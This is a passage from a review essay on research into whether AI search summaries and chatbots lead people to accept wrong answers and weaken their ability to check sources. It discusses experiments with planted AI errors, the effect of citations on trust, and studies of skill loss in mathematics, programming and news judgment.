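The experiment does provide some evidence about people's inclination to open sources. AI Overviews had been part of Google for well over a year when it began, yet people whose summaries were removed clicked about as often on those searches as on searches that had never had one. After the main two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups for the roughly 60 percent of participants who kept the extension, and Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent. People seem to respond quickly to what is on the page, which suggests they hadn't lost the habit of clicking.

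The same was true of people most at ease with AI. When summaries were visible, they made about 0.14 fewer outside clicks per affected search than people less comfortable with it. When the extension hid the summaries, the gap shrank to about 0.01. So they were still willing to open pages when they had no answer yet. But summaries might weaken people's willingness to open a page to test an answer that already looks complete. The experiment also has no records of the same people from before 2024, so it could not detect a partial decline.

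Clicks are an even weaker measure of ability. The students who did badly in the Stanford tests could all open web pages, and in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false stories. An extra click helps only if the person chooses a useful page and judges it well. A missing click doesn't prove a lack of skill either. Someone who practises click restraint may scan the results, find nothing useful and leave, and the log will look the same as if she had read the summary and believed it.

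People's own reports do not fill this gap. Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed 313 university students in China for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*. The students thought it was harder to get better at evaluating AI's answers than at other AI skills, but the researchers did not test whether they had improved.

To measure skill at comparing sources, researchers need to know which pages people opened, what they concluded and whether those conclusions were right. The Employment Policies Institute runs minimumwage.com, so someone who clicks on that site and then on the institute's own site has consulted only one source.

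## Do people notice when a summary is wrong?

Unlike browsing records, experiments let researchers plant mistakes in an AI's answers and see who catches them. In an experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read a wrong explanation from GPT-3.5 did worse than chance. Later experiments have tested for the same weakness with search tools, clickable links and money at stake.

### Mistakes that look like ordinary answers

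In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and to choose the SUV with more cargo space for its length from a pair. Each person made five choices, using either an ordinary search engine built on Microsoft's Bing or a search tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. For the last choice, the researchers used a mistake that the model often made on its own about the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for seats down, and this made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

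| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 min | 1.6 min |
| Average number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the last choice | 93% | 47% |

On the routine choices, people with the AI tool took half as long as people with a search engine and were about as accurate. On the last choice, more than half of the AI group picked the wrong car. They were exactly the people to whom the tool had given the wrong cargo space. None of them asked again, even though the figure was oddly small for a large SUV. At the end, the AI group rated its tool no less reliable than the search group rated the search engine.

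Some people didn't have to notice the mistake because they never saw it. Eleven participants made four or more queries on the last choice, got correct answers to all of them and chose the right car. Most of those who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted the task's instructions into the search box. Similarly, in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, people who pasted in a headline got worse results than people who worded their own search.

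Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 359 people in a university laboratory tried seven such puzzles. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short justification.

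People working alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chat window solved 71 percent when the AI was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. They rejected wrong answers almost three times as often as right ones, so they had some sense of which answers were bad.

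The 80 percent figure overstates the AI's influence. The planted mistake was the one people tend to make on their own, so some of those who followed the AI would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall from 46 to 32 percent is a fairer measure of the harm, although those averages include all the puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

People with access to the AI also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone. Their confidence did not fall reliably as they met more faulty puzzles. In a second experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave half the participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who consulted the AI at least twice, accuracy on the faulty puzzles was 20 percent without the time limit and 12 percent with it.

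Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which they think a person keeps judging the result. The experiments recorded people's answers but not their thoughts, so we can't tell directly whether someone stopped thinking or read the justification and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to the system can be the best choice when it is better than the person.

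### What makes people suspicious

A reader who doesn't know the subject might still notice a mistake if an answer contradicts itself, or if she opens a link and finds something different. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested these possibilities with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight two-choice questions about surprising facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the answer is no). An AI called Theta also answered each question, and half its answers were wrong.

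Theta did not exist, and the researchers had prepared its answers in advance by asking ChatGPT to justify both the right answer and the wrong one. They took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search on their own.

| What came with Theta's answer | Participants' accuracy when Theta was right | Participants' accuracy when Theta was wrong |
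|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| An explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Three links | 73% | 32% |
| An explanation and three links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links alone were more useful, because people given them agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Even so, they got fewer than a third of the questions right when Theta was wrong.

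These scores are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. Theta's mistakes therefore often matched what people already believed. Given only an answer from Theta, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The main experiment had no group without Theta, so it can't show how much the wrong answers lowered people's accuracy.

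Three of the twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. According to the one about Brazil, more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, make the share about half. People were right 30 percent of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 17 percent when it did not. Contradictions seem to help, although those three questions may also have been easier. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, people accepted the wrong answer about 70 percent of the time.

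Participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they had links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9. They then repeated the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. This is close to what Caulfield recommends, but people gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The sample is small and the model dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence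 against follow-up questions, but it suggests they can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

Opening the sources sometimes helped people notice a mistake. One participant had to calculate how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, then looked at the sources, noticed the mistake and got the right number.

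A tool can also highlight figures that may be wrong. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people use an AI search tool built on GPT-3 to make three choices between SUVs. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last choice, where it often made a mistake. One group saw plain text. Another saw a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less, and a third group also saw the more probable numbers in green.

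Accuracy on the last choice was 26 percent with plain text, 53 percent with red only and 58 percent with both colours. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people who put the whole comparison into their first query, 15 of 31 with coloured numbers asked a useful follow-up question on the last choice, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. But the researchers had made sure that later queries used correct measurements. An ordinary AI search might repeat the mistake, or make it with high confidence, and then the colours would help less.

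### Links as a sign of quality

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested whether links make people trust an AI's answers more. In the study, 4,927 Americans read answers from Google's AI to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Participants trusted the same answer more when it had links, and were more willing to share it with a friend. This was equally true when some of the links were faulty.

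This was a fairly weak test of whether people notice bad links. In the faulty version, Li and Aral replaced just one link each in seven of the nine answers with a link that was broken, irrelevant or invented. They left the other two answers alone because Google's own references for them were already bad. Someone who opened a different link, or none, couldn't have noticed the replacement. The experiment shows that people trust answers more for having links, even when no one has established that the links are good. It doesn't show that links make people believe false claims, because Li and Aral never changed the text of the answers. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that citations significantly raise people's trust in a chatbot's answers.

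The results from Kim and colleagues fit this if links reassure people in general while helping the minority who open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but also made them less likely to agree with Theta. However, the linked pages in that experiment were relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the pages that AI summaries cite.

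Li and Aral found that participants trusted the same text slightly more when it was presented as an ordinary search result than as an AI answer, although this difference did not hold up in a stricter statistical test. Highlighting uncertain statements lowered trust, even when other statements were marked in green as confident. A company that wants people to trust its product might therefore want to leave the marks out, but in the SUV experiment such marks roughly doubled accuracy on the faulty choice.

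### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right can decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice changes how often people do this. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants typed their answers and could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

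Details of this kind rarely appear in text online, so language models tend to invent them. The researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got almost all of the questions wrong. In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. In the later experiments, they saw one of three answers the researchers had recorded from it, chosen at random.

In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 percent. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded AI answers and 310 new people. This time, the figures were 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with it.

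The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
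| 812 people, advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 843 people, advice on request, reminders about pay | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 843 people, advice on request, reminders about pay | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 853 people, advice always shown, reminders about pay | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 853 people, advice always shown, reminders about pay | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

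The experiment with 853 people is the closest to reading an AI summary, because the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. Unpaid participants gave about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions without AI and about 92 with it. Most of these extra mistakes replaced an "I don't know", but others replaced correct answers that people knew or could have worked out, since those with AI answered nearly every question and still got fewer right.

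Many of the unpaid participants with AI probably just copied its advice. Two of the eighteen recorded answers, a green turtle and a white uniform, overlap with answers that the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied all the advice would have scored about 11 percent on average. These participants scored between 7 and 11 percent.

Participants in the experiment with 812 people also rated their confidence in each answer. Without pay, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, which could explain why people without AI declined to answer less often in that experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues dropped the question from the next two experiments.

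### What paying for accuracy changes

Payment made people more sceptical of the AI's advice. In the two experiments where they had to request it, paid participants asked for it less often (4.9 times out of six compared with 5.4 in one, and 4.5 compared with 5.3 in the other). Paid participants with AI were right more often in all three experiments. When reminded about the money, they also declined to answer more often, although still far less than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken payment's effect on how often people declined, but found no sign of this.

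In the experiment where the advice always appeared, payment narrowed the accuracy gap between people with and without AI only from 20 points to 13. At the average rates in that experiment, a paid participant would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions with AI, about 4 cents without it, and nothing by declining every question.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 participants solved the same kind of puzzle as before. Half were told straight away whether each answer was right and were offered more money, with 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer. They rejected 42 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the other half. Their accuracy on puzzles where the AI was wrong was 46 percent, compared with 31 percent.

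However, pay and feedback also helped people working without AI. On the one puzzle that each participant solved alone, accuracy was 64 percent with pay and feedback and 42 percent without. Wrong AI advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points with pay and feedback and 12 points without. People became better at the puzzles, but there is no sign that wrong advice became less harmful. Users of AI summaries also seldom get such feedback.

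### Susceptibility and everyday harm

Marcoccia and colleagues made the advice almost always wrong to rule out sensible trust in a reliable tool as the reason people followed it. Their results measure susceptibility, or how far a wrong answer can pull people from the answer they would otherwise have given, rather than how much harm AI does in ordinary use, where most answers may be right. In July 2026 the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were often right, but all three failed the question about Monica's car, a blue Toyota Aygo.

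The average effect of having an AI depends on both kinds of answer. It can be written as

change in accuracy = aG − (1 − a)L

The AI does people no harm on average as long as the share of its answers that are right is at least L / (G + L), where G is the number of points people gain when it is right and L is the number they lose when it is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues estimated L but not G.

| Experiment | Gain when the AI was right (G) | Loss when the AI was wrong (L) | Share of right answers needed to break even |
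|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles, first experiment | 25 points | 14 points | 36% |
| Choosing an SUV, first experiment | 3 points | 46 points | 94% |

The two tasks differ so much because of how well people did without AI. They solved fewer than half of the puzzles alone, so even a mediocre assistant would help. With ordinary search they already chose the right SUV more than nine times out of ten, which left little for the AI to improve except speed. The 94 percent figure is rough because it relies on one faulty question and the 3-point gain may be due to chance. The formula also assumes that people would trust the AI just as much however often it made mistakes.

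Another drawback of testing people with advice that is nearly always wrong is that someone who rejects all of it will do very well, even if she can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Readers of summaries need that ability, and the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave test it better because they mixed right and wrong answers.

### Why people accept the answer

One suggested reason for the copying is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, but none of these experiments tested it. To do so, researchers could have some people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's and show others the AI's answer first. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, so the extent of the copying in their experiments is unusual.

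Fluency is another possible explanation, since a smooth and complete answer may feel true. This fits the finding that Theta's explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. But an explanation's apparent reasons, rather than its style, could also persuade people. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the facts the same and vary only how well the answer reads. Marcoccia and colleagues mention two further possibilities, that people trust the AI or that having an answer available makes committing to one seem to have fewer downsides. They did not test which was responsible.

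The idea that people treat citations as proof has better support, because Li and Aral assigned links at random and found that trust rose even when some of the links were bad. In the experiment with Theta, twenty-nine participants also wrote that they had rejected answers because they lacked sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". Rejecting answers without links might have worked when invented answers rarely had them, but it is little help with AI summaries, which nearly always have them.

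### Failing to check and being unable to check

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the effect of payment that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity". The SUV experiment partly supports this, since coloured numbers were enough to make many people ask again. But neither result rules out a lack of ability. Most paid participants still gave wrong answers to the film questions, and the researchers did not record whether anyone tried to check the advice elsewhere. Larger payments might or might not have closed the gap.

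Other results suggest that ability matters too. Of the people who opened a link when Theta was wrong, 63 percent still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. Some may have only glanced at the page, while others may have read it without finding or understanding the relevant sentence. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, as were people who trusted AI less. The intelligence result makes it unlikely that effort alone explains who catches a mistake, though intelligence is not the same as skill at comparing sources.

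The experiments also gave people little chance to compare sources. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web, and in the SUV experiments people with the AI tool were meant to use only that tool. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids. Someone who would normally have looked up the 4Runner on the manufacturer's website is therefore counted as having missed the error.

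A better test would let people search freely and warn a randomly chosen group that the answer contains a mistake. If that group found the mistake much more often than the others, it would mean that people miss mistakes mainly because they aren't inclined to check. If the warned people looked for the mistake and still couldn't find it, the problem would be a lack of skill.

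## Does ability fall when the AI is taken away?

A reader who can't find the mistake in a summary may have lost the skill by relying on AI, or she may never have had it. One test isn't enough to tell which. Trattner's framework for such tests separates how practising with an AI affects people's later judgments from how much the AI helps while they have it, since the two effects are easy to confuse.

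### What a test of lost skill has to compare

Trattner calls the effect on later judgments the Epistemic Transfer Effect, or ETE:

ETE = average of [Y_later(c) − Y_later(k)]

Here Y is 1 when a person judges a claim correctly and 0 when she doesn't, c is practice with the AI, and k is whatever the comparison group did instead. Everyone takes the later test on new claims, without the AI and with the same other resources. He calls the immediate effect the Tool-Removal Cost, or TRC:

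TRC = average of [Y_now(with AI) − Y_now(without AI)]

Researchers measure the TRC in people who have practised in the same way, choosing at random which new claims these people judge with the AI. Trattner concedes that the name is misleading, because the TRC does not measure lost skill.

In Trattner's invented example, people's later accuracy is 70 percent after practice with or without the AI, and 60 percent after no practice. The ETE is therefore 0 points against unaided practice and +10 points against no practice, while the TRC is 20 points. A company could truthfully advertise that its tool teaches people to judge claims, even though they would have learned as much by practicing without it. Trattner calls the pattern against unaided practice "verification on loan" because the AI adds to people's accuracy only while they have it.

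On the practice-loss view, summaries have replaced ordinary searching, so the most important comparison is with people who keep searching the ordinary web. If AI users later did worse than this group, they would have missed useful practice. Using the AI would itself have done harm if they also did worse than people who had not practised at all.

Neither result would show how much skill anyone had lost, because that depends on how skilled they were at the start. If everyone in Trattner's example had scored 60 percent beforehand, the AI users would have gained 10 points. If everyone had scored 75 percent, all three groups would have declined, and those who did not practise would have declined the most. The claims in the two tests also have to be equally difficult, which researchers can ensure by giving half the participants one list first and the other half the other list first.

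### A month with a fact-checking chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed people for a month to see whether an AI made them better at spotting fake news on their own. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain. Of these, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67.

The study had three sessions, two weeks apart. In each one, participants first judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could search Google and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot.

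| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with the same items just before | +22.4 points in the first session, +15.3 in the second and +26.1 in the third |
| New items just after using the AI, third session compared with first | −15.3 points |
| New items before using the AI, third session compared with first | −6.8 points, not statistically significant |

The average gain of about 21 points with the AI is not surprising. People were judging the same items a second time, after the chatbot had argued for the right answer, and the researchers had removed the six items it got wrong. When people's first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81 percent of the conversations.

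The fall of 15.3 points, which attracted more attention, was measured from the test at the end of the first session, when people had already used the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* nevertheless described it as a decline compared with "before the study started". The test at the start of each later session is better evidence of a lasting change, because by then people had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. It is also the closest the study comes to the delayed test in Trattner's framework.

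On that test, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the third session than in the first. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the data are consistent with no lasting change, but also with a fall as large as the one just after AI use. Rani and colleagues think that people partly recovered between sessions, and that the larger fall just after AI use came at least partly from short-term dependence on the AI or from fatigue. With so few participants, it is hard to be sure that the two falls really differed.

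The study's main weakness is that nobody did the same sessions without the chatbot. By their third session, people may have been bored or in a hurry to collect their payment, so their accuracy might have fallen even if they had never used AI. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a group without AI would help separate these explanations from an effect of the chatbot.

The study also used only 49 news items, and each person judged four new ones after each conversation. If the items in the last session happened to be harder than those in the first, accuracy would fall even if people's ability stayed the same. Trattner warns that if researchers have not matched sets of items for difficulty, a difference in accuracy between them is not a measure of skill loss.

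The decline was almost entirely on fake items, where accuracy just after AI use fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed, but it should have risen if people had just become readier to call everything real. This makes it more likely that they had become less alert to signs of fakery or worse at recognizing them, although the estimate for real items is too imprecise to rule out a small rise.

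Judging a headline and a picture is also a different task from comparing sources. One participant wrote that the chatbot had taught them to look for a story on several credible sites. Another wrote that the chatbot stressed checking several sources but did the checking for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process". The second comment fits the idea that people had less practice at comparing sources, but the researchers scored only whether people called the items real or fake, not how well they could compare sources.

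### Health claims a week later

Trattner's paper also reports part of a study on health claims. The researchers randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise on ten claims in one of three ways. One group saw the AI's verdict straight away, another had to commit to a judgment before seeing it, and a third practised with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 of them came back to judge 16 new claims, with evidence cards but no verdict from the AI.

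The later test was inconclusive about whether the two AI groups differed. The odds ratio was 0.79, apparently in favour of seeing the verdict first, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.62 to 1.002. The researchers also could not establish that the groups were within five percentage points of each other.

Comparing the AI groups with the people who practised with sources would be a more useful way to find out whether using the AI harmed people's skill. Trattner's paper does not report that result and leaves the full analysis to a separate manuscript. Even that comparison would show only whether the AI groups had learned less. The study can't show whether anyone's skill had risen or fallen, because it had no group without practice and used a fixed set of claims at each stage.

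An earlier part of the study shows how easily the usefulness of an AI can look like a loss of skill. Soon after practising, people in the AI groups judged eight more claims, the first four with the AI and the last four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 69.2 percent in the group that saw verdicts first, and from 92.1 to 64.3 percent in the group that had to judge first. But the AI had been giving people correct answers, and they always judged the unaided claims last, when they may have been tired. Trattner does not accept these figures even as a measure of the TRC.

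The AI in this study was always right, and the chatbot in the study by Rani and colleagues was nearly always right. In his later theory paper, Trattner says such an assistant might teach people less than one that sometimes errs, because they have less reason to check it. He calls this an "accuracy paradox". In his simulations, which again assume correct feedback after every claim, simulated people who practised with an assistant they knew made mistakes were about 3.6 percentage points more accurate 90 days later than those whose assistant was always right. He says the theory doesn't cover what happens to skills people already have.

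Small effects are hard to measure. Trattner calculates that a test of 18 claims would need about 530 people in each group to rule out a difference of more than two points. Most studies of unaided performance are much smaller, so when they find no difference, a small loss is still possible.

### Experiments in mathematics, reading and programming

Most of the randomized evidence comes from studies of other skills. Bastani and colleagues (2025) worked with about a thousand high school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students with a basic version of the AI did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The exam was in the same 90-minute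 session as the practice, so the result shows that students learned less from their practice, not that they lost something they already knew.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with American adults. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so people could get an answer by typing a single word. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. The second experiment added a short test beforehand, and the third used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

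| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved, after AI | Final problems solved, no AI | Final problems skipped, after AI | Final problems skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could solve three by copying from the AI. The AI group shrank from 191 people to 185 and the other group from 163 to 120, so the AI group probably kept more of its weaker participants. When the researchers based exclusions on the test given beforehand, the gap fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

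People lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so skipping a problem is some evidence that they were less inclined to try. Extra skipping explains only part of the gap in the second experiment. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people who had used the AI solved about 79 percent of the problems they attempted, compared with 83 percent for the others.

The participants were adults who could already do simple fractions, and they were unlikely to have forgotten how after using the AI for less than a quarter of an hour. They may have missed the warm-up the other group got from the practice problems, or become less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that people find unaided work more laborious after getting instant answers. If the same were true of search, people might lose patience with opening pages. Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives little sign of this, since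 people clicked readily once their summaries were gone.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. These people solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as the group without AI. The two kinds of user had similar scores beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

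Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the others. They had also not completed the tasks significantly faster.

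The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This result is the closest parallel to source checking in these experiments, because people also need to be able to find errors to catch an AI's mistakes.

Here too, people who asked for explanations did better than those who only wanted code. Four participants who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent and took only about two and a half minutes longer on the tasks. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says the people who learned most used the assistant "to build comprehension". With so few people in each group, these averages could easily change in a larger study.

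In the first of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure that people followed the rules. In online studies that only ask people not to use AI, both groups may therefore include people who used it, which would usually make a loss of ability look smaller than it is.

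### Effects over months and years

These experiments tested people within minutes, so they can't show what regular use does. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county, using up to 30 months of homework and exam records. About 80 percent of the students had started using AI by June 2025. The researchers compared the change in each student's results after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

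| Outcome | Estimated effect of starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | from 64 to 45 minutes |
| Monthly closed-book exams, after about six months | −20% |
| College entrance exam, after about two years | −18% |
| High school entrance exam, after about two years | −24% |

Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies underestimate the long-run harm of AI. They trace most of the losses to the 81 percent of AI users whose homework was unusually quick and accurate, which suggests they copied it. Students who used AI but spent about as long on their homework as non-users had only small losses. The losses therefore seem to come from skipping practice rather than from using AI itself.

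The students chose whether and when to start using AI, which is the main reason for caution. A teenager who is losing interest in school may, for that reason, both turn to AI for her homework and do worse in exams. The method assumes that without AI, the results of users and non-users would have moved in parallel. The students also reported their starting dates in a single survey, although teachers told them to look up when they had registered for their AI apps.

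The monthly exams covered recently taught material, so much of the fall probably reflects material students never learned. Similarly, a teenager who has always used AI summaries may never have learned to compare sources. The study can't show whether an adult who already compares sources well would get worse at it.

A study of colonoscopy comes closer to that question because it concerns professionals who already had the skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. According to Trattner, the rate fell by about a fifth after several medical centres began using AI, from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

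A comparison of two periods can't establish that AI caused the decline, though MIT News describes the result as doctors getting worse after using AI. For example, the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. Spotting a growth on a screen is mainly a visual skill, which may fade at a different rate from the more deliberate skill of comparing sources.

### Studies that found no loss

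Not every study finds a loss of skill. Karny and colleagues (2024) had people make decisions in a changing situation with help from an AI. Trattner reports that the AI improved their performance while they had it, and that the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a benefit afterwards. This suggests that harm is not inevitable, although the study could have missed a loss.

Trattner also cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues (2026), who gave management consultants GPT-4 for data science tasks. The consultants did the tasks better with it, but when they later answered questions without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. This comparison resembles the choice between AI summaries and web search. The result looks like Trattner's "verification on loan" because the AI users gained no lasting advantage but showed no sign of having fallen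 behind.

In a randomized experiment by Reyes, students who had access to AI learned more and still had the gains a week later. Their essays hardly improved while they had the AI but were better in style and relevance a week later, when they wrote without it. These later gains were larger among students who used AI to explain concepts than among those who had it write text. One apparent reason for the gains is that students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. AI may have led them to do more of the kind of work that, according to the practice-loss view, it should replace.

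*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another success, a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy. They did the communicating themselves while the AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. An AI summary nearly reverses these roles, because the AI does the work and the reader is left to assess it.

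The table compares the main studies that reported a drawback, and the study of health claims, on the points that matter for showing a loss of skill.

| Study | Comparison group without AI | When people took the unaided test | Did people already have the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | No | Minutes after using the AI, and two weeks after | To some extent |
| Health claims, reported by Trattner | Practice with sources, result not given | About eight days after | To some extent |
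| Bastani and colleagues | Yes, assigned at random | In the same session | Mostly not |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, assigned at random | Immediately after | Yes |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes, assigned at random | In the same session | No |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Yes, but students chose | During months or years of use | Mostly not |
| Budzyń and colleagues | No | After AI came into use | Yes |

The randomized experiments give good evidence that people learn less when an AI gives them the answers. The evidence that people lose a skill they already had is much weaker. It comes mainly from the colonoscopy study, which had no comparison group, and from the uncertain decline in the study by Rani and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' participants already had the skill, but they used the AI too briefly for the skill to fade.

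None of these studies asked people to find independent sources on the open web and compare them. If source comparison is like mathematics or programming, young people who rely on summaries will probably learn less of it than they would by practising. But the loss may be smaller than in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, because the students there who worked without AI were solving problems their lessons had prepared them for, while casual searching seems to have taught most teenagers little.

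### Why surveys cannot show a decline

Gerlich's 2025 survey, *AI Tools in Society*, found that people who used AI more often did worse on measures of critical thinking and did more cognitive offloading. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, by Lee and colleagues, surveyed knowledge workers about their use of AI the same year. According to Shen and Tamkin, these workers reported less mental effort and lower confidence when they used AI.

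Gerlich's result may mean that AI use weakens critical thinking, that people less inclined to think critically use AI more, or that something else, such as age or education, affects both. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations, however many people take part. Shen and Tamkin point out that both surveys are observational, and Liu and colleagues cite the surveys to explain why they ran randomized experiments.

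Lee and colleagues' result concerns effort, and saving effort is one of the main reasons to use AI. A worker who thinks less about a report because the AI drafted it may still be able to think just as hard when she writes one alone. People also judge their own skills poorly. Over the month of Rani and colleagues' study, about a quarter of participants grew more confident that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes, while the group's accuracy just after using it fell.

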